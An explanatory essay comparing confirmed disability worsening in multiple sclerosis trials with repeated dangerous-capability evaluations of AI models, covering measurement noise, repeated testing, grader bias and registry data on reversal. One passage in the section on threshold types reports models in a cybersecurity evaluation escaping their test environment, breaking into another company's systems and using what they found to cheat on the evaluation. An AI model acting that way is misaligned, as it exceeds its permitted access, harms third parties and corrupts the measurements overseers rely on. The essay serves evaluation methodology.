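# Do confirmed threshold crossings last? Repeated dangerous capability evaluations and the evidence from multiple sclerosis trials

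## What it means to confirm a threshold crossing, in patients and in AI models

A threshold crossing is a test result at or beyond a level that the testers fixed in advance. It is confirmed once at least one later test shows it again. Multiple sclerosis drug trials have relied on confirmed crossings since the 1990s, counting a patient as worse only if a rise in a disability score is still there some months later. AI companies also use thresholds when they test new models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. A crossing can oblige them to add protections, and a second round of tests may then serve as a check on the first.

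A second positive result may not mean that a threshold crossing will last, because a good part of the confirmed worsening in multiple sclerosis patients later disappears. It is less clear whether an AI model's crossing could disappear in the same way, and the answer depends partly on what sort of threshold the model crossed.

### Multiple sclerosis and its disability scale

Multiple sclerosis is a chronic disease of the brain, optic nerves and spinal cord. It damages nerve fibres and myelin, the substance that covers most of them. Levin's *Multiple Sclerosis (MS)* describes the usual course as a gradual decline in which periods of fairly good health alternate with episodes of worse symptoms. An episode counts as a relapse if new or worse symptoms last at least a day, have no fever to explain them, and follow about a month of stability. Most patients start with this relapsing form. *Deciphering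 Multiple Sclerosis Progression* (Meca-Lallana, Berenguer-Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 35% and 50% of them later enter a phase of slow, steady deterioration, and that about 15% of all patients deteriorate steadily from the start.

Patients often recover from a relapse, but recovery often takes months. Koch, Moral and colleagues (2023), in *Relapse recovery in relapsing–remitting multiple sclerosis*, followed 240 relapses in a large drug trial called CombiRx. In 84% of them, the patient's disability score returned to its earlier level during the trial, and the median time to recovery was 111 days. Of the patients who recovered, fewer than half did so within 90 days and 80% within 180. A neurologist who re-examines a patient three months after a relapse will therefore often find a raised score in someone who is still recovering.

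The score is the Expanded Disability Status Scale, or EDSS. A neurologist examines the patient and assigns a number from 0 (a normal examination) to 10 (death from multiple sclerosis), in half-point steps from 1 upwards. Föttinger, Krajnc and Bsteh (2026), in *Assessing treatment response in multiple sclerosis*, explain that the number combines an assessment of walking with grades for eight functional systems, including movement, sensation, vision and bladder control. Up to about 4, the score mostly reflects the neurologist's findings in the examination, and above that it mostly reflects how far the patient can walk. At 4.0 a patient can walk 500 metres without help. At 6.0 a patient needs a stick or similar aid to walk 100 metres, and at 7.0 a wheelchair for most purposes.

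A one-point change does not mean the same thing at both ends of the scale. Two neurologists can also score the same patient differently, and a patient's own score fluctuates over a few weeks. Koch and colleagues compared scores from two visits, typically 22 days apart, at the start of the CombiRx trial. Among 849 mildly affected participants, only 42% had the same score both times, while 27% had a higher score at the second visit and 31% had a lower one.

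Trials nonetheless need a yes-or-no answer to the question of whether a patient got worse. The European Medicines Agency does not accept an average change on the scale as an adequate measure of a drug's effect, as Meyer-Moock, Feng and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic literature review and validity evaluation of the Expanded Disability Status Scale*, report. It recommends counting the patients who reach a certain score, or whose score changes by enough and stays changed. The usual rule sets "enough" by where the patient began:

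| EDSS at baseline | Rise that counts as worsening |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 points or more |
| 1.0 to 5.5 | 1.0 point or more |
| 6.0 or above | 0.5 points or more |

If the neurologist finds the rise again after a set interval, usually 3 or 6 months, the patient has confirmed disability worsening (CDW). Older papers, and some recent ones, call it confirmed disability progression. The interval is needed mainly because relapses can raise the score temporarily. Föttinger and colleagues note that researchers increasingly prefer the 6-month interval for trials because it produces fewer false alarms. Neurologists call confirmed worsening with no relapse near it (in one common version, none in the preceding 90 days) progression independent of relapse activity, or PIRA.

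Not all research groups follow the usual rule exactly. For patients with a baseline of 5.5, some require an increase of half a point instead of one point. Others reset the baseline when a patient improves. *Treating to target in multiple sclerosis* (2024), a review of outcome measures, counted 672 different definitions of EDSS worsening in the literature.

### One patient, five visits

A hypothetical patient enters a trial with an EDSS of 2.0, has no relapses, and sees her neurologist every six months for two years. With that baseline, her score must rise by one point, to 3.0, for her to count as worse.

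| Month | EDSS | Rise from baseline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | – | Baseline |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Worsening, unconfirmed |
| 12 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Worsening, confirmed at 6 months |
| 18 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Still above the threshold |
| 24 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Below the threshold: confirmed, but not sustained |

At month 6 the patient's score of 3.5 crosses the threshold, but she may have had a bad week or a strict examiner. At month 12 her score is 3.0, which is still high enough, so the trial records confirmed worsening. That result depends on the confirmation rule. Bsteh, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting definitions of disability accrual in relapsing multiple sclerosis*, accepted any later score that still showed the minimum rise. A stricter rule requires a later score at least as high as the first raised one. Under that rule, the 3.0 at month 12 could not confirm the 3.5 at month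 6, and the trial would have to wait until month 18, when a second score of 3.0 confirms the first.

If the trial had ended at month 18, it would have recorded her worsening as sustained, meaning that it held at every later test up to the end of follow-up. After the month 24 visit, her worsening no longer counts as sustained, but it is still confirmed, so a trial that counts confirmed worsening still counts her. A crossing can be called sustained only up to a given date. Healy, Engler and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of Definitions of Sustained Disease Progression in Relapsing-Remitting Multiple Sclerosis*, studied 929 patients at a Boston clinic and found that the longer they followed a patient after worsening, the more likely they were to see it reverse. Persistence, the share of confirmed crossings that have not reversed, therefore means little without a stated time.

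Confirmed worsening is often not sustained. *Toward a Unified Definition of Progression Independent of Relapse Activity* (Portaccio, Betti and colleagues, 2025) applied both definitions to 30,203 patients in the Italian national register, followed for an average of 11 years. Measured from the first visit, 49.8% had worsening confirmed at 24 weeks, but only 32.7% had worsening that lasted. Bsteh and colleagues applied 1,440 definitions to Austrian registry data. On average, they found worsening in 36.4% of follow-up periods when they required no confirmation, and in 20.4% when the worsening had to last for at least 24 weeks and until the end of the period.

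Some of the papers swap the terms "confirmed" and "sustained." Healy and colleagues use "sustained" for a rise at two consecutive visits, which is confirmed worsening in the sense used above. *Neurofilament Light Chain Concentration in the Prediction of Treatment Response* (2026) uses "confirmed" for worsening that lasts for the rest of the recorded follow-up.

### Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities

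A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), a capability is dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether a capability is dangerous therefore depends on who uses it, because a state laboratory already has much of what a novice lacks.

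Testers begin with a set of tasks. Some are written questions, for instance about what went wrong in a virology experiment, and the testers compare the model's answers with those of human specialists. Other tasks require the model to act. In a "capture the flag" exercise, it has to break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so a program can score the result. The most expensive evaluations involve people. One group of novices gets the model, another gets only ordinary online resources, and the testers compare how far each group gets with a laboratory task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes all of these methods in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, its survey of current practice. The cheap tests are quick but often connect only indirectly with real harm, and the realistic ones take too much money and time for developers to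 run on every model.

A run is one complete pass of a model through the tasks. Two runs of the same model can give different scores because a model normally picks each word of its output partly at random. In a task of several hundred steps, an early difference can lead to an entirely different sequence of later steps.

The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A tester who puts dangerous questions to the public version of a model may learn mostly that it refuses them. The Frontier Model Forum's list of good practices includes testing versions with reduced safety restrictions, sometimes with further training in the capability of concern, and matching the effort that a realistic attacker could manage. EDSS results also depend somewhat on test conditions, since a tired patient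 walks less far, but a neurologist cannot give the patient better tools and a hundred times longer to finish.

Several developers have published frameworks that set out how they will act on the results. In some, a model that reaches a named capability must have certain safeguards, such as limits on who may use it or tighter security around its files. In others, the developer also assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which it said called for stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

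### What kind of threshold

The EDSS rule compares a number with a cutoff. Thresholds for AI models are more varied, and a re-test serves a different purpose depending on the type of threshold.

A single success is sometimes enough to confirm a threshold crossing. Suppose the threshold is that a model can find an unknown flaw in a well-protected system and exploit it without human help. One genuine success meets that threshold, even if the model then fails ten times in a row. The failures would show that the feat is rare or hard to bring out, but not that it never happened. The crossing could be overturned by evidence that the success wasn't genuine, for example because a person had helped or the answer was in the training data. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated test environment, compromised the systems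 of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation, according to CSIS. A score obtained that way is worthless as a measure of performance on the intended tasks, but the attack is very strong evidence that the models can break into computer systems, and failures in later runs would not change that.

A threshold can instead be a success rate. The model must solve at least half of the tasks, match human experts, or raise the success of novices by a set amount. This kind of threshold is the most similar to the EDSS, because testers compare a noisy measurement with a fixed threshold. A model whose true success rate is exactly at the threshold will score above it in about half of runs and below it in the rest, even though the model hasn't changed. A model whose true rate is far above the threshold will hardly ever score below it.

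Experts judge other thresholds by weighing test results, their own trials of the model and what they know about attackers, and no single score decides the matter. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that internal evaluations "in addition to expert assessments" had led it to conclude that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. It reached a firmer verdict on 1 September, after more evidence and additional evaluations. "Confirmed" may not be the right word for this sequence. Confirming an EDSS rise means repeating the same measurement and finding the rise again, whereas OpenAI reached a new and stronger conclusion from more evidence.

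### What "does it stay confirmed?" asks

For a patient, the question is fairly plain: will the rise still be there if the neurologist examines her again later in the same way? For a model, it could mean whether the same model would cross the threshold again under the same conditions, whether it would cross under changed conditions, or whether the developer's decision would stand.

Changed conditions can move a result in either direction. A weaker prompt or a smaller computing budget may put a model below a threshold that it had passed, and better methods may put it above one that it had missed. The Frontier Model Forum expects such improvements, because people outside the company keep finding new prompting strategies and building new tools, which may bring out abilities months after launch that nobody could bring out before. It suggests that developers leave a margin for this or treat results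 as valid for a limited time. It also recommends several runs with varied prompts as a check on consistency. That is sensible, but it combines two of the questions, because if the score changes, the tester cannot tell whether the new prompt changed it or whether the old prompt would also have given a different score the second time.

A developer's decision can stand even if a later test doesn't repeat the result behind it, and it can be reversed without any new result. A developer may keep its safeguards after a lower score on a re-test because it thinks missing a danger is worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. The Forum gives much the same reason for sending borderline models on to further tests. The developer may also redefine the threshold or conclude that the original tasks measured the wrong thing. The invented patient's chart has no close counterpart to these choices, because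 a fixed rule determines the verdict from the scores.

The remaining case is a repeat run of the same model under the same conditions, and here the analogy between patients and models is weakest. A patient's body changes between visits. Nerves recover, inflammation flares up or subsides, she gets older, and she may start a new drug. When her score falls back at month 24, she may have improved or the earlier scores may have been too high, and nobody can tell which from the chart alone. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how it responds. Once a developer freezes the weights, the model in the second run is identical to the model in the first, so it cannot have recovered as a patient might. It also has no record of the tasks from the first run unless the testers supply one.

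Companies often keep training a model between an early test and its release, so the weights stay fixed only if the company chooses to freeze them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods for checking that a later version has stayed close to the tested one are not yet reliable. A test of the later version counts as a test under changed conditions. But if the weights and the conditions are both fixed, recovery can't explain a different result. If the second run falls below the threshold, the cause is chance, in the model's output or in the scoring. If the second run also crosses it, chance may still have produced both crossings. The likelihood of that depends on how often the test gives a false positive and on whether an error in one run makes the same error more likely in the next.

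## Probability theory: what a second positive test can show

Suppose testers give a frozen AI model 100 tasks and set the threshold at 50 successes. Assume for now that the model has the same chance of solving every task, and that one attempt has no effect on the next. Its score then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a weighted coin.

A model with a true success rate of 45% scores 45 on average, so it belongs below this threshold. But its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 5, and it reaches the 50 successes needed to cross the threshold in about 18% of runs. A model with a true success rate of 55% crosses in about 87%.

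If the testers run each model twice, the chance of two crossings is the square of the chance of one, or about 3% for the weaker model and 75% for the stronger. The second run therefore removes more than four-fifths of the weaker model's crossings, but also about an eighth of the stronger model's.

### How far to trust a confirmed crossing

These percentages give the chance that a model of a known kind will cross the threshold. Testers instead see the crossings and want to know which kind of model produced them. The share of positive results that are correct is called the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the stronger kind is among the models tested.

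The stronger model has an 87% chance of crossing the threshold on a single test and the weaker model has an 18% chance, so one crossing multiplies the odds in favour of the stronger model by about 4.7. Two crossings multiply them by about 22.

| Share of stronger models among those tested | Share among models that cross once | Share among models that cross twice in two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 96% |
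| 1 in 10 | 34% | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 18% |

If half of the models are of the stronger kind, a confirmed crossing is correct 96% of the time. If only one in a hundred is, most confirmed crossings are false, even with the same test and rule.

Now suppose that half of the models are of each kind and that the testers run every model with a confirmed crossing a third time. About 16% of them score below the threshold on that run. About 79% of these are of the stronger kind, so they are above the threshold and had a bad run. A failed run divides the odds that a model is of the stronger kind by about six, but the two crossings had multiplied those odds by more than that. So a confirmed crossing can be correct and still not be sustained.

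A failed re-test is even weaker evidence when the test often misses real effects. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated what happens when researchers repeat published experiments with samples of the original size. For results in experimental economics that only just met the usual standard of statistical significance (a p-value of 0.05), they estimated a 16% chance, before any repetition, that the true effect was close to zero. A successful repetition reduced that chance to 2%, because effects near zero seldom succeed on repetition. A failed one raised it only to 21%, because real but modest effects often fail too.

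### Repeated looks

The 3% figure for the weaker model assumes that the testers run it exactly twice. If they run it ten times, it has about a 24% chance of crossing twice in a row. If any two crossings out of ten count, the chance is 57%. Pooling all ten runs and requiring 500 successes out of 1,000 would be much safer, because the weaker model would reach that total in less than one in a thousand ten-run series, while the stronger model almost always would.

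Repetition can also hide a crossing if a developer re-runs a worrying test until it gets a reassuring score. The stronger model scores below the threshold of 50 in about 13% of runs, so it has a 76% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs.

Statisticians call this the problem of repeated looks. It also arises within a single test if testers check results as they come in and stop when the results are to their liking. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated comparisons of game-playing agents with no true difference between them. Stopping as soon as an ordinary confidence interval excluded zero produced a false finding in 61% of 2,000 cases. In a simulation with fewer looks, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) found a false positive rate of 16%, compared with the 2.5% expected from one planned look.

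Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, studied repeated looks and repeated attempts together. A skill is a packaged set of instructions that an AI agent reads when a task calls for it. Online registries test agents with and without a skill to decide whether to list it. In simulations, a standard significance test repeated after every task accepted useless skills in 20% to 34.5% of cases instead of the intended 5%. Even if a registry prevents this, authors can still get useless skills accepted by resubmitting them. A useless skill submitted 20 times eventually passed in 42.4% of cases.

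Their remedy for repeated looks treats the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, on each task, bets part of it that the skill will help. If the skill is useless, the bets are at best fair, so the stake isn't expected to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore look after every task and accept the skill once the stake reaches 20, while keeping the error rate at or below 5%. For resubmissions, Chettupalli and Dingari divide a fixed error allowance among an author's attempts, so that later attempts face a stricter test. This reduced the 42.4% to 2.4%. Both protections need more data. On one public benchmark with ten paired results per skill, no betting test accepted any skill.

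### When both tests share an error

Squaring the chance of one crossing gives the chance of two only if the results are independent. The two results needed for confirmed worsening on the EDSS are not independent, even if the neurologist makes an independent error at each visit, because the trial compares both later visits with the same baseline score.

The size of the problem depends on how noisy the scores are. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Expanded Disability Status Scale & Kurtzke Functional Systems Score*, a summary of research on the scale, gives a standard error of 0.47 points when different examiners score the same patient. The figure comes from a study of 125 patients, most of whom had progressive disease. We can treat the scale as continuous, although it moves in half-point steps, and assume that the errors follow a normal distribution.

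If a patient's true disability never changes, any change the trial records is the error at the later visit minus the error at baseline. Each error has a standard deviation of 0.47, so their difference has a standard deviation of 0.47 × √2, or about 0.66. One point is about 1.5 of these standard deviations, so a rise of at least one point occurs by chance about 6.6% of the time.

If the rises at two later visits were independent, both would reach one point 0.44% of the time (6.6% squared). The actual figure is about 1.8%, four times as high, because both rises are measured from the same baseline score. If that score happens to be too low, it inflates every later rise. In the false confirmed rises, the baseline is on average about 0.9 points too low, so even a perfectly accurate later score would show a rise of nearly a point.

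Requiring a rise at three follow-up visits instead of two lowers the false rate only from 1.8% to about 0.8%, whereas it would fall to 0.03% if the results were independent. Averaging two baseline scores and still requiring a rise at two later visits lowers it slightly more, to about 0.6%. Some glaucoma researchers use both precautions. *Incidence and Risk Factors of Recurrent Visual Field Progression in Glaucoma* compared each new test of a patient's field of vision with the mean of two baseline tests, and required a significant decline at the same points on three consecutive examinations.

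The shared baseline is a bigger problem when a trial examines patients repeatedly. If a trial examines the stable patient eight times after baseline and accepts a one-point rise at any two consecutive visits, she has about a 7% chance of at least one false confirmed rise.

All of these figures are sensitive to the standard error. The AbilityLab summary also gives standard errors of 0.24 and 0.62 for two examiners who each re-scored patients they had already seen. A stable patient shows a false one-point rise less than 0.2% of the time at the lower standard error and about 13% of the time at the higher one, where a false confirmed rise occurs about 4.5% of the time. The worked example therefore illustrates the mechanism better than it estimates how many patients in a real trial have false confirmed worsening. Estimating that number requires patient data.

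### The same tasks, grader and human baseline

Two runs of an evaluation can share sources of error, even though an AI model has no baseline visit. The most obvious source is the set of tasks. Suppose that the 100 tasks are a sample from a large pool, and that the weaker model can solve 45% of the pool. The original example assumed that every task is equally hard. At the other extreme, the model solves a given task either every time or never. It still has an 18% chance of being tested on a set on which it scores 50 or more, but it will get the same score on that set in every run, so the confirmation rule removes no false crossings. If half of the variance in its score comes from the choice of tasks and half from the run, a false confirmed crossing occurs about 8% of the time, compared with 3% in the original example and 18% at this extreme.

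*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging many runs on the same questions reduces prediction noise, but re-running those questions can't reduce data noise or measure it. Wang allows an exception where the specific questions are what matters, as with a famous unsolved problem. Some danger thresholds fit this exception, because a model that can break into one particular critical system is dangerous even if it fails at other tasks. When a threshold stands for a general ability, a second run on new tasks is a better check than repeating the old ones.

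The runs may also share a grader. Testers often use a second language model to mark the answers, because human specialists are slow and expensive. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct answers but also 15% of wrong ones. The weaker model gives 45 correct answers on average, of which the grader accepts about 43, and 55 wrong ones, of which it accepts about 8, so its recorded success rate is 51%. It then crosses the threshold in about 62% of runs. It crosses in two runs out of two about 38% of the time, compared with 3% without grading errors. The grader also raises the stronger model's score, from 55% to 59%, but this does little to offset the weaker model's extra crossings. If the two kinds of model are equally common, the stronger kind's share of confirmed crossings falls from 96% to 71%.

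A longer test makes this worse. The misgraded model crosses a threshold of 500 in about 75% of runs with 1,000 tasks, and the equivalent threshold in about 98% of runs with 10,000 tasks. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that extra tasks make a biased conclusion more precise but do not reduce the bias. Repeated grading has the same limit. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) distinguishes a grader's random fluctuations, which shrink when testers average several gradings, from its systematic error, which does not.

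A panel also helps little if its members are copies of one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested such panels and found that predictions assuming independent errors differed from the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one benchmark. Allowing for correlated errors reduced the difference to 0.8 points. Increasing the number of votes from one to five raised one small grading model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

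Grading errors can also depend on which model is being graded. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. An evaluation with a weak grader could therefore miss a threshold crossing by a strong model, and a second run with the same grader could miss it again.

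Unlike a patient's misread baseline, a grader's bias is something that testers can measure afterwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend having people check a sample of the answers to estimate the grader's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). The corrected success rate is then

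(recorded rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.51 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.36 ÷ 0.80 = 0.45, the true rate. In practice, the sample gives only estimates of the grader's two error rates, and the uncertainty in those estimates makes the result uncertain too.

The closest counterpart to the patient's baseline is a human score that testers measure once and then use as the threshold. Suppose that experts in general would solve 50 of the 100 tasks, but the few who took the test averaged 45. The weaker model would then match "expert performance" in about 54% of runs, and twice in a row about 29% of the time. Testers cannot discover that the experts' score was too low by running the model again.

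*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, compared models with only five people. Its best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. After allowing for the small samples of people and questions and for variation between runs, the researchers were 95% confident only that GPT-5 was at the 86th percentile or higher. Variation between runs contributed less uncertainty than either small sample, so more runs would have left most of the uncertainty in place. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline and how uncertain its result is.

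A baseline can also go out of date. In simulations by Chettupalli and Dingari, registries that compared new results with an outdated stored baseline accepted useless skills 65% to 99% of the time, whichever statistical test they used. The betting test did not prevent this, because its guarantee requires the two versions of the agent to run side by side.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose that half of all the models are of each kind, and that the testers re-run only the models that crossed the first time. These models average about 55.6 successes in the first run and about 53.3 in the second. The average falls even though no model has got worse, because some models crossed through luck that doesn't carry over to the second run. The fall is largest for the weaker models, which average about 52 successes in the run in which they crossed and 45 in the next.

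This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by measurements closer to the average. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, explains that the effect grows with measurement error and is more noticeable when researchers follow up only the people they selected for an extreme first result. Re-testing only the models that crossed the threshold selects them in the same way, so we should expect a lower second score even if the model, the tasks and the grader are unchanged.

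The effect is strongest just beyond a threshold. Vu and Faridani estimate that a result in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05 has about a one-in-four chance of reaching significance again when the experiment is repeated with the same sample size. Most such results overstate a smaller effect that may well be real, so the estimate doesn't mean that three-quarters of them are false.

In patients, regression to the mean can also look like lasting worsening. When a baseline score is too low by chance, later scores return to the patient's usual level and stay there. On a chart, the rise and plateau look like permanent damage. Entry limits can add to the problem by admitting some patients whose usual score is above the limit but who happened to score lower at the entry examination. The CombiRx trial, whose data Koch and colleagues analysed, admitted only patients with an EDSS of 5.5 or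 less.

### How many tests should agree?

Two crossings out of two is only one possible rule. An "r-of-k" rule asks for at least r crossings in k runs. For the two models in the 100-task example, with independent runs, the chances of meeting various rules are:

| Rule | Model with a 45% success rate | Model with a 55% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 18% | 87% |
| 2 of 2 | 3% | 75% |
| 2 of 3 | 9% | 95% |
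| 3 of 3 | 0.6% | 65% |
| 3 of 5 | 5% | 98% |

When testers require every run to cross the threshold, they get few false alarms but miss many models that are truly above it. Requiring only a majority of five runs to cross makes both errors less common than they are with a single run.

*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) works out what happens to such rules when the tests tend to make the same mistakes. The paper is about release gates, which are tests a model must pass before its developer may deploy it. In its main example, the developer has 1,000 unacceptable models and 10 acceptable ones. An acceptable model passes each test 95% of the time, and an unacceptable one passes 30% of the time. The developer wants 99% of the models that clear the gate to be acceptable.

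If the tests are independent and a model must pass all of them, each test multiplies the ratio of acceptable to unacceptable models by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.17. The ratio has to rise from 1:100 to 99:1, a factor of 9,900. Seven tests raise it by a factor of about 3,200 and eight by about 10,100, so eight are enough. About 66% of the acceptable models pass all eight.

Pollanen then gives each model a hidden trait that affects its results on every test. For example, an unacceptable model with a hard-to-detect flaw is more likely to pass them all. The latent correlation measures the strength of this effect on a scale from 0 to 1. It applies to the underlying scores, not to the passes and failures. At a latent correlation of 0.3, the developer needs 74 tests to reach the 99% target, and only 30% of acceptable models pass them all. At 0.5, the developer needs 5,182 tests, and fewer than 10%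 of acceptable models pass them all.

The EDSS example has the same structure. Half of the variance in each recorded rise comes from the shared baseline score, so the two rises have a latent correlation of 0.5. Re-running an AI model on the same tasks with the same grader may also produce a high correlation, but its size has to be measured. A developer that guesses it wrongly can release many more unacceptable models than it expects. In another of Pollanen's examples, a developer tests 500 models on 12 benchmarks, requires a pass on every one, and assumes a latent correlation of 0.2. It expects to release 0.4 unacceptable models on average. If the true correlation is 0.4, the average is 4.3. These figures are calculated from chosen values, not measured from any company's process, and they assume that a single hidden trait accounts for all the dependence between results.

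Pollanen's gate clears models, so requiring more passes is the cautious choice, but a danger threshold flags them, so requiring more crossings makes it easier for a model to go unflagged. If a model is flagged only when it crosses the threshold in both of two runs, staying below it in either run is enough to avoid the flag. This is equivalent to a Pollanen gate that requires only one pass out of two.

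Requiring a second crossing therefore makes flags more reliable and clearances less reliable. If runs are independent and there are equal numbers of stronger and weaker models, 14% of the models cleared under a single-run rule are stronger ones. That share rises to 21% if a model must cross the threshold in both of two runs to be flagged. It falls to about 3% if one crossing in either run is enough, but testers then flag a third of the weaker models too. We can't tell from probability theory alone which rule is best, because that depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one.

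## Patient registries: how often confirmed worsening later reverses

Most drug trials in multiple sclerosis last two or three years, which is too short to show whether a confirmed rise in disability is permanent. Registries can follow tens of thousands of people for a decade or more, but they have no placebo group, and they rely on scores that neurologists record at ordinary clinic visits with no fixed schedule. Four of the main studies of reversal use the same registry, MSBase, which gathers records from specialist centres around the world. Their results agree fairly well, but partly because they share patients.

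### Longer confirmation, fewer reversals

Kalincik, Cutter and colleagues (2015), in *Defining reliable disability outcomes in multiple sclerosis*, analysed 16,636 MSBase patients who each had at least three EDSS scores. The median patient had nine scores over 5.7 years. The researchers defined worsening in 48 ways, by combining three choices of baseline, two rules for how much the score had to rise, four confirmation periods (3, 6, 12 and 24 months), and a choice between counting every confirmed event and counting only those that held at all later visits. A score from the first 30 days after a relapse could start an event but couldn't confirm one.

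Among events with at least five years of later follow-up, 70% of those confirmed at 3 months persisted for five years. The share was 74% for events confirmed at 6 months, 80% at 12 months and 89% at 24 months. These figures use the first visit as the baseline and the usual rule for the size of the rise. Trials normally confirm worsening at 3 or 6 months, so if trial patients behave like these registry patients, more than a quarter of the worsening that trials count is temporary.

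Kalincik and colleagues also required a reversal to be confirmed by scores below the threshold at two consecutive visits at least three months apart. The hypothetical patient from the first section, whose score dropped to 2.5 at month 24, would therefore still count as persistently worse until another visit confirmed the drop. Fewer events count as lasting under the stricter standard that Portaccio and colleagues applied to the Italian register, which required the rise to hold at every later visit.

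The 70% figure is somewhat uncertain. Kalincik and colleagues also drew survival curves, which include events with shorter follow-up. On those curves, only 22% to 26% of the events confirmed at 3 months had reversed after ten years. They do not explain why this is lower than the 30% that reversed within five years in the main analysis. But they thought their persistence figures might be too high for trials, because trials examine patients more often and frequent visits are associated with more reversals.

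Ten years later, *Standardized Definition of Progression Independent of Relapse Activity (PIRA)* (Müller, Sharmin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for worsening without a relapse. It applied 360 definitions to 33,303 patients with relapsing disease. Depending on the definition, between 75% and 92% of events were followed by five years without a confirmed improvement.

Almost all of that range comes from the length of the confirmation period. Persistence was 75% to 79% under every definition with a 6-month period, 82% to 84% with 12 months, and 89% to 92% with 24 months. The other choices, such as how long a patient must have been free of relapses, changed persistence by only a few percentage points.

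Müller and colleagues recommend a 12-month period. The counts in their supplement show what happens when only that part of their recommended definition changes:

| Confirmation period | Events with at least 5 years of follow-up | Lasted 5 years | Reversed within 5 years | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8,729 | 6,636 | 2,093 | 76% |
| 12 months | 7,936 | 6,540 | 1,396 | 82% |
| 24 months | 7,004 | 6,377 | 627 | 91% |

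A longer confirmation period reduces the number of reversals by 70% but hardly changes the number of lasting events. It works mostly by giving temporary worsening time to disappear before anyone counts it. If researchers wait two years, a larger share of the events they count will last, but they could get most of the same information by confirming at six months and continuing to follow patients.

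The percentages also make worsening confirmed over longer periods look somewhat more lasting than it is. The five years run from the first raised score, so an event confirmed at 24 months has only three years left in which to reverse. Epidemiologists call a stretch in which the outcome cannot occur "immortal time", and because of it Müller and colleagues ran an additional analysis from the date of confirmation. The table allows a rough correction. After a 6-month confirmation, 24% of events reversed in the remaining four and a half years, or about 6% a year on average. After a 24-month confirmation, 9% reversed in three years, or about 3% a year. Worsening that has already lasted two years is therefore more stable from then on than worsening that has lasted six months, but the difference is smaller than the 24% and 9% figures suggest.

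Reversals don't stop at five years either. Under the recommended definition, persistence was 82% at five years and 77% at the end of follow-up.

### Which events reverse

Kalincik and colleagues found that worsening was more likely to reverse in younger patients, in those with relapsing disease, and after a small rise in the score. Disease duration made no independent difference. Women were more likely than men to recover from events confirmed at 3 months, which the researchers attribute to women having more relapses.

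Patients with more frequent visits had more worsening and more reversals, probably in part because each visit is another chance to record either one. Patients whose condition is changing may also see their neurologists more often. The link between visit frequency and reversal was weaker for events with longer confirmation periods, as we would expect if some of the short-lived events were noise.

In *Confirmed disability progression as a marker of permanent disability in multiple sclerosis* (2022), Sharmin, Bovis and colleagues tested whether a patient's condition at the time of a worsening event predicted later improvement, using 14,802 events confirmed at 6 months in 8,741 MSBase patients. The rate of improvement was 31% lower for each extra point the EDSS score had risen. It was also lower in older patients, in those who already needed a walking aid (an EDSS of 6 or more), and in those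 with damage in more functional systems. It was 28% higher in patients who had relapsed in the month before the event.

Worsening in sensation or in functions controlled by the brainstem, such as eye movement and speech, was more likely to reverse than worsening in movement, which tended to last.

The researchers combined these features into a score and checked it on events that they had held back. One of their examples is a 40-year-old man with relapsing disease whose EDSS rose from 5.5 to 7.5 without a recent relapse, with five functional systems affected. He scores 2.0. By the same formula, a 30-year-old woman with relapsing disease, a one-point rise, two affected systems and worse sensation would score about 0.6. Among the held-back events with five years of follow-up, the results were:

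| Score | Events | Lasted at least 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 325 | 72% |
| 1.51 to 2.5 | 158 | 88% |
| 2.51 to 3.5 | 33 | 94% |
| Above 3.5 | 1 | 100% |

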